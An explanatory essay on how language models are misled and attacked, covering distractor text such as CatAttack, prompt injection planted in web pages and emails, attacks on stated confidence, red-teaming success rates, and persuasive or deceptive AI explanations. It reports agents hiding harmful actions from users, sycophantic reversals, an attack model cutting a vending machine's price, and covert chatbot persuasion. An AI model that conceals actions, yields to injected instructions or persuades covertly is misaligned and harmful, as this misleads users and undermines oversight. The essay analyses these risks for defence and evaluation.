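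Models' vulnerability to irrelevant text has limits and may be shrinking. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) cites an earlier study in which one irrelevant clause cut accuracy on school maths problems by up to 65%. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most of the models stayed accurate with 32 irrelevant rules in the prompt, and several made no mistakes with 128. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) added superfluous steps to worked solutions and omitted necessary ones, and neither change hurt the performance of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or two Claude 4.5 models.

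### False premises and suggested answers

A question can also mislead a model by assuming something untrue or by changing a detail of a well-known puzzle. In about 8% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model either accepted a false premise or solved the original version of a puzzle that the researchers had altered. When a model misses such a change, the user gets a fluent answer to the wrong puzzle. This may happen because the training text contains the original puzzle and its answer many times but never the altered version.

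People also accept false premises in questions. When Kelly and colleagues asked about an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty. Someone who asks a question with a false premise usually believes the premise, so she is unlikely to notice that the answer has accepted it. For example, a doctor might ask what a patient's raised level of some substance means when the laboratory report is wrong. A model that explains the raised level helps her towards a wrong diagnosis, even if everything it says about the substance is true. The false result could be an accident, or someone could plant it to mislead her.

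A user who objects to a correct answer gives the model a false premise after it has answered. Models trained on human approval have some incentive to give way, and earlier work on sycophancy found that models trained to be warmer endorsed users' mistaken beliefs more often. This undermines the common practice of checking an answer by asking the model whether it is sure. If a model gives way to 40% of objections whether its answer was right or wrong, the user can't tell from a reversal which it was. The user needs to know how much more often the model abandons wrong answers than right ones.

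### Sentences found by automated search

An attacker can deliberately search for the distractions that work best. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, automated this search with a method called CatAttack. Their target, DeepSeek R1, is slow and expensive to query because it reasons at length, so they did most of the searching on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model from the same developer.

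The search started with 2,000 maths problems and dropped the 382 that V3 already got wrong. For each of the rest, another language model added text before or after the problem, V3 answered, and a judging model compared the answer with the known solution. If V3 was still right, the cycle repeated with a new addition, up to 20 times. The search found an addition that made V3 answer wrongly for 574 of the 1,618 problems, or 35%.

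The researchers then gave those 574 altered problems to R1, which got 114 of them wrong. When people checked the altered problems, only 60% had kept their original meaning, and about 80% of those showed a genuine error. By these figures, roughly 55 of the 114 were real successes. From them, the researchers picked three additions that could go at the end of any problem: general advice about money, a fact about cats, and a question suggesting a wrong number.

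The study reports that R1's error rate tripled on 225 further problems, from 1.5% to 4.5%. The higher figure counts a problem as failed if any of the three additions led to a wrong answer. Even without the additions, a model with a 1.5% error rate would fail at least once in three independent tries on 4.4% of problems. The tripling is therefore weak evidence that the additions cause errors, unless the unaltered problems also got three tries.

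Of the separate additions, the suggested number had the largest effect, doubling R1's error rate, though only to about 3%. It was also the addition that most resembled an ordinary user's hint. The advice about money raised the error rate by a factor of 1.7, and the fact about cats, which gave the study its name, left it unchanged.

The additions also made answers longer. At least 9.9% of responses from OpenAI's o1 and 6.0% from o3-mini grew to more than double their usual length, but the study gives no error rates for those two models. Users experience this as a slower answer or a larger bill.

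All of these models are now old. The 2026 tests of irrelevant text are reassuring about GPT-5.5's average accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues used random words and did not search for those that would reduce accuracy the most.

Models that do well on tests remain open to attack because an attacker can deliberately choose unusual text that random sampling would rarely turn up. Training adjusts a model to do well on text like its training data, and ordinary tests draw on similar material, so very rare inputs have almost no effect on training or test scores. If one odd wording in 1,000 makes a model fail on some question, an ordinary user will probably never type it, but someone who can try 5,000 such wordings has a 99% chance of finding at least one that causes the failure.

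An attacker who can try many times doesn't need good odds on any single attempt. CatAttack's search succeeded on about 35% of problems, which is roughly what we would expect if each of its 20 attempts had an independent 2.2% chance of success. Developers can add the failures they find to the training data, but they can't cover every possible input, because even a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{80}$ different strings of 20 words.

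Attackers can reduce the effort further by searching for adversarial inputs on one model and using them on another. They then need no access to the target until the attack itself, and a sentence that works on any problem can be attached to questions they have never seen.

### Instructions and claims planted in web pages

An attacker may be able to edit material that a model reads for a user, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, even though they usually can't edit the user's question. In a prompt injection, this material contains instructions that redirect the model, for example to recommend a particular product. The user may never see these instructions, because they can be invisible on the page or deep in a document she asked the model to summarise.

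The attack works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the web page as one sequence of tokens. Training teaches the model to follow some parts and treat others only as information, but because this behavior is learned, it can fail on unusual inputs.

One proposed defence is to mark untrusted text more clearly. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) tested presenting such text to models as if it were output from a software tool, which was meant to make them less likely to follow instructions in it. When the researchers replayed attacks on school maths problems against GPT-5.4-mini with moderate reasoning, results looked similar with and without this wrapping. They had not optimised the attacks for that setting, and attacks that were optimised might have shown a difference in either direction.

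Models are getting harder to redirect with prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) describes much better blocking in specific cases. A reader of the post disputed the view that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general. He accepted that models reading a single stream of tokens may always make some mistakes about which tokens to trust, but thought other designs could avoid this.

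An attacker can also publish a false claim without including any instructions to the model. There is then no command to detect, so the model would have to recognise that the claim is false or the source unreliable. The attacker still needs the model to find the page. If a language model ranks the search results, attackers can add text that moves a page up or down the list, and they can develop that text on a different model from the one they target.

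A planted page is especially hard for users to guard against because the source they would check is the one that misled the model. They think they are reading the result of a neutral search. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links raised people's confidence in wrong answers even though most participants never clicked one. Users who do click find a page that agrees with the answer. Checking the citation can reveal that a model misreported its source, but users need an independent source to discover that the page itself is false.

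### Attacks on stated confidence

Some users and software rely on the confidence number a model states. A company might send answers to customers automatically when the stated confidence is at least 80% and pass the rest to an employee. An attacker who can change that number can control which answers the employee reviews, even without changing the answers themselves.

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether altered prompts could lower the confidence a model states in its answers. Some attacks made small changes to the question, such as typing errors, synonyms and missing words. A program kept the changes that reduced the stated confidence, if an automatic measure still rated the new question as similar to the original. Other attacks added a string of words to the developer's standing instructions, where it would affect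 every later question. The program developed these strings over several rounds by combining the most successful ones and replacing some words at random.

The attacks mainly targeted Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, both now old. Substituting, swapping and removing words lowered the stated confidence on 42.5% of questions, by an average of 17.6 points on those questions. It also changed 42% of the right answers, though some of those changes may be reasonable, since removing a word can change a question's meaning. GPT-4o's confidence fell about as often (on 37.9% of questions) but by less (11.1 points).

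The added strings had less consistent effects. In the worst case, one lowered average confidence by 29.5 points. Across all tests, they lowered it by 10.3 points for Llama but only 1.6 for GPT-3.5. Random words about uncertainty lowered it by 0.3 points for Llama and 0.8 for GPT-3.5.

Most defences against the attacks failed. Rewording the prompt before the model sees it should break up a carefully built string, but it also changed Llama's stated confidence on 34% to 92% of harmless prompts, depending on the test. Randomly changing the prompt had a similar drawback. Filters that look for suspicious text let most of the attacks through.

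Obadinma and Zhu tested only attacks that lower confidence. In the company's system, such an attack would send employees good answers they didn't need to see, and a user might reject a right answer because its stated confidence was 70% instead of 90%. Obadinma and Zhu argue that attacks can also raise confidence, but have less room to do so because the models' stated confidence is already high.

That habit may be the more serious problem for anyone who relies on the stated confidence. In another test, the researchers used inputs from an existing collection, altered to make models misjudge the sentiment of a text. These inputs lowered accuracy but reduced the stated confidence by at most 5%. When the researchers deleted words from questions one at a time, starting with the most important, the average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even after most of the question was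 gone. An attacker may therefore not need to change the confidence at all to get a wrong answer past the company's 80% check.

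## Red-teaming and what its failure rates mean

Developers pay people or train other models to attack their systems so they can find damaging inputs before attackers do. Many now publish the share of these attacks that worked, called the attack success rate. This rate depends on who attacked, what they could see, how often they tried and what counted as success, so it is rarely the chance that the model will fail a particular user, though she might read it that way.

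### How an exercise runs

The organisers start with a target behaviour, such as giving instructions for a weapon or sending a user's private data to a stranger. They decide what access attackers get, which may be only a chat window or control over one web page that the model will read. They recruit the attackers, limit the time or the number of attempts, and choose a person or program to judge which attempts succeeded. A useful report gives all these choices along with the failure rate.

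*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large exercise at Anthropic, in which 324 American crowdworkers tried to make an AI assistant behave badly in conversation. After each message, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, so each message had two chances to produce a failure. At the end of the conversation, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers let them decide what counted as harmful.

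The workers made 38,961 attacks, but about 50 people made roughly 80% of them, so the results mostly reflect what a few persistent people could do. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other kinds did not. Prompting a model to be helpful, honest and harmless gave no significant protection, although the same team's earlier tests on fixed questions had suggested it worked.

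Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind replaced the human attackers with a language model in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). The model wrote 500,000 questions for a chatbot, and a classifier labelled 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) offensive. When the researchers trained the attacking model to provoke offensive replies, its success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The higher rate came from a much narrower search that repeatedly exploited one weakness.

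### Experts, competitions and automated search

Expert testing is the most traditional method. Experts can recognise a dangerous answer that a crowdworker would miss, but they often produce a list of problems instead of a failure rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of red-teaming as an "existence proof", and its criticisms concern exercises that claim to measure something.

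Public competitions involve more attackers and produce more data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models acting as agents, with access to tools such as email, a code editor or a web browser. Each attacker controlled part of one document, message or page that the agent would read. Attackers could see the preceding conversation and knew which harmful action they had to cause.

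To succeed, an attack also had to leave no trace in the agent's reply. In one of the 41 scenarios, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the agent encounters hidden instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out. If the attack succeeds, the summary looks ordinary and the user has no reason to doubt it.

After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues consider these rates upper limits for single-turn attacks, because real attackers usually know less about the agent and its task.

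*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a similar challenge in spring 2025 that covered 22 models. Gray Swan has since made the later competition a recurring event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 and a bug bounty that pays the public to attack agents in software that companies use.

Automated attackers have improved greatly since 2022. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained only to attack. GPT-Red earned rewards for causing failures, while the models defending against it earned rewards for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger attacks. On a copy of the Gray Swan competition, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

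The difference is large, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts on either side. A program can try far more often than a person, so the comparison may partly measure the number of attempts. More attempts are useful to a developer who wants to find as many failures as possible. The missing counts matter more to anyone who wants to know whether the program's individual attacks were better.

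### Why a rate needs a number of attempts

The 84% and 13% are shares of scenarios in which at least one attack worked, while the 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 is the share of attempts that worked. Counted by scenario, the failure rate for Opus 4.5 in the same competition was 35%, because at least one attack worked on 13 of the 37 behaviours in the final results.

If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

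$$1-(1-p)^k$$

At $p = 0.01$, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are seldom independent, because some targets are easy and others nearly impossible, and an attacker who fails on a hard one will probably keep failing. The table compares two hypothetical sets of targets with the same 1% average success rate per attempt. In the first set, each attempt has a 1% chance of success on every target. In the second, each attempt has a 10% chance on a tenth of the targets and no chance on the rest.

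| Attempts on each target | Beaten at least once, all targets alike | Beaten at least once, a tenth of targets weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 392 | 98% | 10% |

Published results lie between these extremes. According to VentureBeat, the system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a 17.8% success rate for a single attack on the model as it operated a computer through its screen. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%. If the attempts were independent and the targets equally vulnerable, eight attempts would have been enough to reach that rate, and 200 would have made success practically certain. Additional safeguards lowered the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%. The figures of 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so the test may have used only a small set.

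Comparisons between attack methods often ignore how many tries each method gets. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an established one. The new method got 392 responses to each harmful request, and the study counted a success if the response that the method's scoring program ranked highest was harmful. The established method got only one response. Even a request with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries.

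They also tried the simplest possible attack, sending Llama 2 7B the same harmful requests 50 times each, unchanged. With the model's word choice set to be very random, this worked on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published attack methods had scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge. Much of the success of such methods may therefore come from repeated attempts.

Attackers can also do better than the formula predicts, because they learn. In the Gray Swan competition, successes against some models came faster once someone found a template others could adapt. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Defences that stopped a fixed list of attacks have often failed once attackers adapted to them.

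### How the judge changes the rate

Someone or something has to decide which attacks worked, and its mistakes affect the rate. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected reported rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail on 50% of attacks, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The reported rates can still be 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge recognises 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures on one system, but recognises 90% and wrongly counts 30% on the other. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the bias.

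False alarms distort results most when real successes are rare. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attacks as successful, independently each time. A model that resists every attack would then have a 63% chance of appearing to fail at least once in 100 attempts. Exercises that allow many attempts need either a very reliable judge or a second check of every apparent success.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured how much automated judges disagree about whether an attack succeeded. They used one attack on two older models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and scored the same 1,040 responses with eight judges from published studies. The attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. A human annotator found rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, not a significant difference, but two of the automated judges ranked the models in opposite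 orders.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Some of this disagreement was error. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 of Llama 3's responses that the annotator did not count as harmful, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. In other cases, the judges applied different definitions of harm. When asked for fake news, one model wrote an absurd story about pirates, which some judges considered harmful and others considered a joke. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

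The human labels came from one person, so they are a reference point and not the truth. Wan and colleagues also note that an annotator may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country because it sounds plausible. Annotators can therefore have the same difficulty judging false answers as the users the test is meant to protect.

In most scenarios, the Gray Swan competition reduced these errors by using a program to check whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then judged whether the reply had concealed it. Because an attempt had to pass both checks to count, the published rates were lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its published rate, and hid it in about half of those cases. Claude Opus 4.5 hid its harmful actions in about a quarter of cases. All harmful actions matter for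 estimating lost money, but a study of misplaced trust has reason to count only the hidden ones.

Developers and attackers also disagree about individual cases. SecurityWeek reports that a researcher claimed to have broken the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs had not come from that model and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

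### Results from 2026 system cards

The figures below come from several kinds of test, so only those in the same row are meant to be compared. Each is the share of attacks that succeeded, except in the browser row, which gives the share of test environments that attackers breached.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web browser, no safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6: 80.41% | Claude Mythos Preview: 0.68% |
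| Web browser, with safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6: 7.43% | Claude Mythos Preview: 0% |
| Coding, attacker adapts | Claude Opus 4.8: 2.09% | Claude Fable 5: 0.41% |
| Instructions typed into the chat | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.05% | GPT-6 Sol: 0.01% |
| Instructions in outside material | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-6 Sol: 2.87% |

The browser figures come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, and the coding figures come from an article by the agency Digital Applied (2026). The GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October results for GPT-6 Sol as the share of attacks the model resisted. The two OpenAI reports may not be based on identical tests, so the small improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to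 GPT-6 Sol are uncertain.

Failure rates can go out of date quickly, as the browser result shows. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and by April Anthropic had a model that attackers breached in only one of 148 environments. A user who remembered the 80% would have greatly overestimated how vulnerable the newer model was. She would also have been wrong about Opus 4.6 if her version included the safeguards.

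Both OpenAI models were much more vulnerable to instructions hidden in web pages and files than to instructions in the chat. This is worse for users, who can see what they type but seldom read everything an agent reads for them. A single "robustness" figure that combined the two routes would depend mainly on how many attacks of each kind the testers included.

Other tests measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests from its own user. OpenAI reports that on a set of requests for forbidden help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These results matter to potential victims of hacking, but they don't indicate whether the model's answer to an ordinary question is right.

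### What the figures mean for a user

Suppose a model is right on 97% of ordinary inputs and 30% of attacked ones, and attackers have tampered with 2% of the inputs. Its average accuracy is

$$0.98 \times 0.97 + 0.02 \times 0.30 = 0.957$$

A user who gives each answer a 95.7% chance of being right is almost perfectly calibrated overall, but she is too pessimistic by about one percentage point on ordinary inputs and too optimistic by about 66 on attacked ones. In 10,000 answers, she sees 294 ordinary errors and 140 caused by attackers. Attacked inputs are 2% of the total but produce about a third of the wrong answers.

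Those 140 errors are also likely to do more harm, because attackers will concentrate on questions where a wrong answer benefits them, such as which investment to buy or where to send a payment. If they have tampered with 20% of the inputs on one of these subjects, accuracy there falls to about 84%. The user can't detect this drop from her experience with recipes and grammar.

Red-teaming can help estimate accuracy on attacked inputs, but not the share of inputs that attackers have tampered with. That share depends on what people ask, which pages the model reads and how much money can be made by misleading it. The system-card figures above don't provide the 30% either, because they measure harmful actions and broken rules, not wrong answers. A model that ignores every hidden instruction may still repeat a false claim from a web page.

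A low success rate per attempt can also understate the risk to users, because an attacker can practise privately and publish only what works. GPT-Red did this with a vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It refined its attacks on a simulation and then used them on the real machine, where it achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks that had already succeeded against a Claude or GPT model worked on that model again at least half the time. For someone whose agent reads a page containing one of those attacks, the risk is closer to 50% than to 0.5%.

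### Finding failures and ruling them out

The best argument that red-teaming makes trust more justified is that developers fix the weaknesses it finds. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. One class of attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also checked that the new model had not become safer only by refusing more legitimate requests or losing ability. Users therefore have a good reason to trust GPT-5.6 more than GPT-5.1 with a web page full of strangers' comments.

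The 0.05% failure rate calls for more caution because it measures resistance to the same attacker that supplied the training material. Another attacker may try different attacks. OpenAI reports that training its attacking models further has uncovered new threats that can break existing models.

Red-teaming can prove with one successful attack that a model has a weakness, but it cannot rule out weaknesses, however many attacks fail. This is the main objection to treating a good result as proof of safety. Perez and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a search that finds no model failures is evidence of low risk only on the kind of inputs tested. In the Gray Swan competition, successful attacks on every model kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that participants were running out of weaknesses to find.

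Claude Opus 4.6 had no failures in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Like a user's spot checks, these tests could miss a low failure rate. Even if the attempts were independent, they can confidently rule out only rates above about 1.5%. At a 1.5% failure rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. This also assumes that future attackers resemble the testers.

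Red-teaming cannot show that a model is safe against all attacks, but users can act on weaker evidence. They already accept locks and medicines that testing has not shown to be perfect. A red-team result can justify letting an agent read email while still requiring the user's approval before it sends money, if the test covered that kind of agent and gave attackers a realistic number of tries.

None of these exercises measured how users respond to the published figures. The choice of figure could matter a great deal, because the same result can sound reassuring or alarming depending on how it is reported. GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of attacks in outside material. At that rate, a model facing 53 independent attacks has about a 79% chance of failing at least once.

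## Attacks that aim at the user's trust

An attack meant to make a user buy a bad investment succeeds only if the user accepts the wrong answer. Red-teamers usually count an attack as successful when the model does something it shouldn't, but this attack fails if the user rejects what the fooled model says. It can also succeed without fooling the model, for example if someone makes the explanation of a mistaken answer more convincing before the user sees it.

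### Changing only the explanation

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan call this an adversarial explanation attack. They describe a decision made with AI advice as a path:

$$x \to \text{AI model} \to (\hat{y}, e) \to H \to y_h$$

Here $x$ is the question, $\hat{y}$ the model's answer, $e$ the explanation, $H$ the person and $y_h$ that person's decision. The attacker can change only how the explanation presents the answer, not the question, the options or the answer itself, so the attack works by making the model's own errors persuasive.

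An attacker might get this control by altering the standing instructions of a hospital's diagnostic tool, training the model on doctored examples, or intercepting the text on its way to a web page. Someone with that access could often change the answer too. The restriction is mostly useful for research, because it isolates the effect of an explanation.

The attacker picks one option in each of four dimensions, where a plain version is always available.

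| Dimension | Options besides the plain version |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning mode | What-if comparison, list of deciding factors, analogy, step-by-step derivation, stated uncertainty, change of perspective |
| Evidence | Citations and statistics, equations and proofs |
| Style | Flattery, empathy |
| Format | Visual emphasis, such as bold type or tables |

This gives 7 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 126 possible framings.

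### The trust miscalibration gap

To measure an attack's success, the researchers ask readers for a trust rating $T$ from 1 to 7. For question $q$ and framing $s$, the trust miscalibration gap is

$$\Delta T(q,s) = \mathbb{E}_u\bigl[T(u,q,e_A(q,s))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_u\bigl[T(u,q,e_B(q))\bigr]$$

where $e_A$ is the crafted explanation of a wrong answer, $e_B$ is an ordinary explanation of the right one, and $\mathbb{E}_u$ is the average over readers $u$. A positive gap means that readers trust the wrong answer more than the right one, and a negative gap means that they trust it less.

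If readers rate the right answer 5.0 on average and a wrong answer with a crafted explanation 4.8, the gap is −0.2 and the attack has kept nearly all of their trust. If they rate the wrong answer only 3.0, the gap is −2.0 and they have largely seen through the attack. The name is confusing because good judgement produces a large negative gap, while a gap of zero means readers trust the wrong answer as much as the right one. A reader who rates everything 2 also produces a gap of zero, but an attacker would gain little from her.

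### What 205 readers trusted

The experiment had 205 participants from an American university and a crowdwork site. Each saw 40 multiple-choice questions with an AI's answers, 10 right and 30 wrong. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the explanations for the answers, and the researchers removed the least convincing ones. Participants rated their trust and gave their main reason for it.

In about 65% of cases, that reason was the explanation itself. Within this group, trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a gap of 0.06 that could easily be due to chance. Fan and colleagues conclude that people trust wrong and right answers almost equally.

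That comparison leaves out many of the people who caught the errors, because people who recognise a wrong answer will probably cite their own knowledge as the reason. Participants who cited their own knowledge rated wrong answers 4.47 and right ones 5.76. Across all ratings, the averages were about 4.4 for wrong answers and 4.8 for right ones, a gap of 0.37. It is still worrying that wrong answers received about 92% as much trust as right ones.

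Survey participants reported how much they trusted the explanation but did not answer the questions themselves, so the study has no data on reliance, the decision $y_h$ at the end of the path. The study also had no group that saw answers without explanations, so it can't show how much of the trust came from the explanations.

### Which subjects, framings and readers were most affected

The gap varied widely between subjects.

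| Subject | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 | +0.51 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 | +0.34 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.76 | 4.68 | −0.08 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 | −1.03 |
| Social sciences and law | 5.04 | 3.92 | −1.12 |
| Politics and history | 5.00 | 3.71 | −1.29 |

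The gap also varied with question difficulty, as rated by GPT-4o, from −1.29 on easy questions to +0.20 on hard ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that people defer to the explanation when they can't check the answer. That would explain a gap near zero but not a positive one, since readers who can't tell right from wrong should trust both equally. The wrong answers in medicine and business must have looked better than the right ones, perhaps because the questions had tempting wrong options.

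Citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone generally worked better than flattery or empathy. The framing with the largest gap, +0.91, combined citations or statistics with a neutral tone and visual emphasis.

The detailed ranking of framings is less reliable. All ten of the least effective framings used equations or proofs, but so did five of the ten most effective. The researchers used proofs only for mathematics and logic, where they had just 162 ratings of right answers for comparison, so many of these framings probably ranked very high or very low by chance.

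Younger participants and those with less education distinguished least between right and wrong answers. The gap was −0.14 for those aged 18 to 24 and −0.48 or further from zero in every older group. It was about −0.2 for people without a bachelor's degree and between −0.5 and −0.6 for those with one. Some participants came from a university, so many of the youngest may not have finished their degrees, and the age and education results may partly reflect the same people.

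The paper also lists people who already trusted AI among the most vulnerable. Those who strongly trusted it rated wrong answers higher than those who strongly distrusted it (4.61 compared with 3.65). But they rated right answers higher still, at 5.78, so their gap (wrong minus right) was −1.17. The strong distrusters rated right answers 3.60 and barely distinguished them from wrong ones. Which group looks more vulnerable depends on whether we measure the level of trust or the gap. Each group had only four or five people, so we can't be confident in either conclusion.

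### Repeated detection

Participants' trust also seemed to fall as they detected more attacks. Their next trust rating averaged 4.1 after one detected attack and close to 2.0 after ten in a row. During streaks without detected attacks, the next rating rose from 4.2 to more than 5.8.

However, "detected" here means only that the participant gave a wrong answer a rating of 1 to 3. Nobody told participants which answers were wrong. Someone who rates nearly everything low will have long streaks of detections followed by another low rating, even if no detection affected her later ratings. The next rating differed by only 0.01 points depending on whether the previous answer was right or wrong. Over the whole survey, trust fell by about 0.2 points, a small change for people who had seen 30 wrong answers.

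### Deceptive explanations of news headlines

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured whether an AI's explanations change what people believe, which trust ratings don't show. The 589 American participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). They then saw an AI's verdict, which was sometimes wrong, and could revise their rating. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, a model that is now very old.

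When an AI called false headlines true without explaining why, belief in them rose by 0.71 points. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief by another 0.32 points, so the wrong verdict alone accounted for more than two thirds of the total effect. Wrong verdicts also lowered belief in true headlines, and deceptive explanations lowered it further.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did, and suggest this may be because false claims are more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that ratings could move further in the deceptive direction. If a reader rates a true headline 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, an honest explanation can raise her rating by at most 1 point, while a deceptive one can lower it by 3.

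Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less when the stated reasons, even if true, would not have established the verdict. Among people shown a deceptive explanation, those who rated their own knowledge higher believed false headlines slightly more. But they gave that rating after reading the explanation, so the explanation may have made them feel better informed.

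An earlier version of the work, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), also covers trivia, and one of its examples contains an error. The "honest" explanation describes an aircraft's black box as matte black, while the "deceptive" one correctly describes it as bright orange. The error got through even though all of the researchers had independently checked the trivia, as they had the headline explanations, with guidance from a professional fact-checker.

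### Covert persuasion about politics

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company that wanted to influence its users quietly would instead wait for a suitable moment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well that works in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service and recruited American voters to use it.

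After 3,160 people had used a chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned them to groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

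The covert campaign moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a more sensitive three-question scale, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively.

The covert chatbot had few chances to argue. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen it mention basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. By the end, 40% had still never seen a mention. The rarity of mentions doesn't fully explain the small effect, because the estimated effect on people who did receive an argument was only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert chatbot's remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

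Timing may also have widened the difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas many users had seen the covert arguments days or weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099. The researchers did not randomise who had a recent opening, so this result only suggests that timing mattered.

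On five-point scales, users of the covert chatbot rated it 0.13 points higher for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for bias than other users rated the normal version, and they were 0.14 points less inclined to keep using it. Yet they trusted it just as much and sent about as many messages. They knew from the start that they were in a study and might see persuasive material.

### Open persuasion and false claims

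The 21-point effect fits other evidence that chatbots are very persuasive when people engage with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The models moved opinions on British policy by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had helped choose the issues and researched them in advance. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

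When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the models' effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. When the researchers limited a model to human-length messages at human speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the model did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

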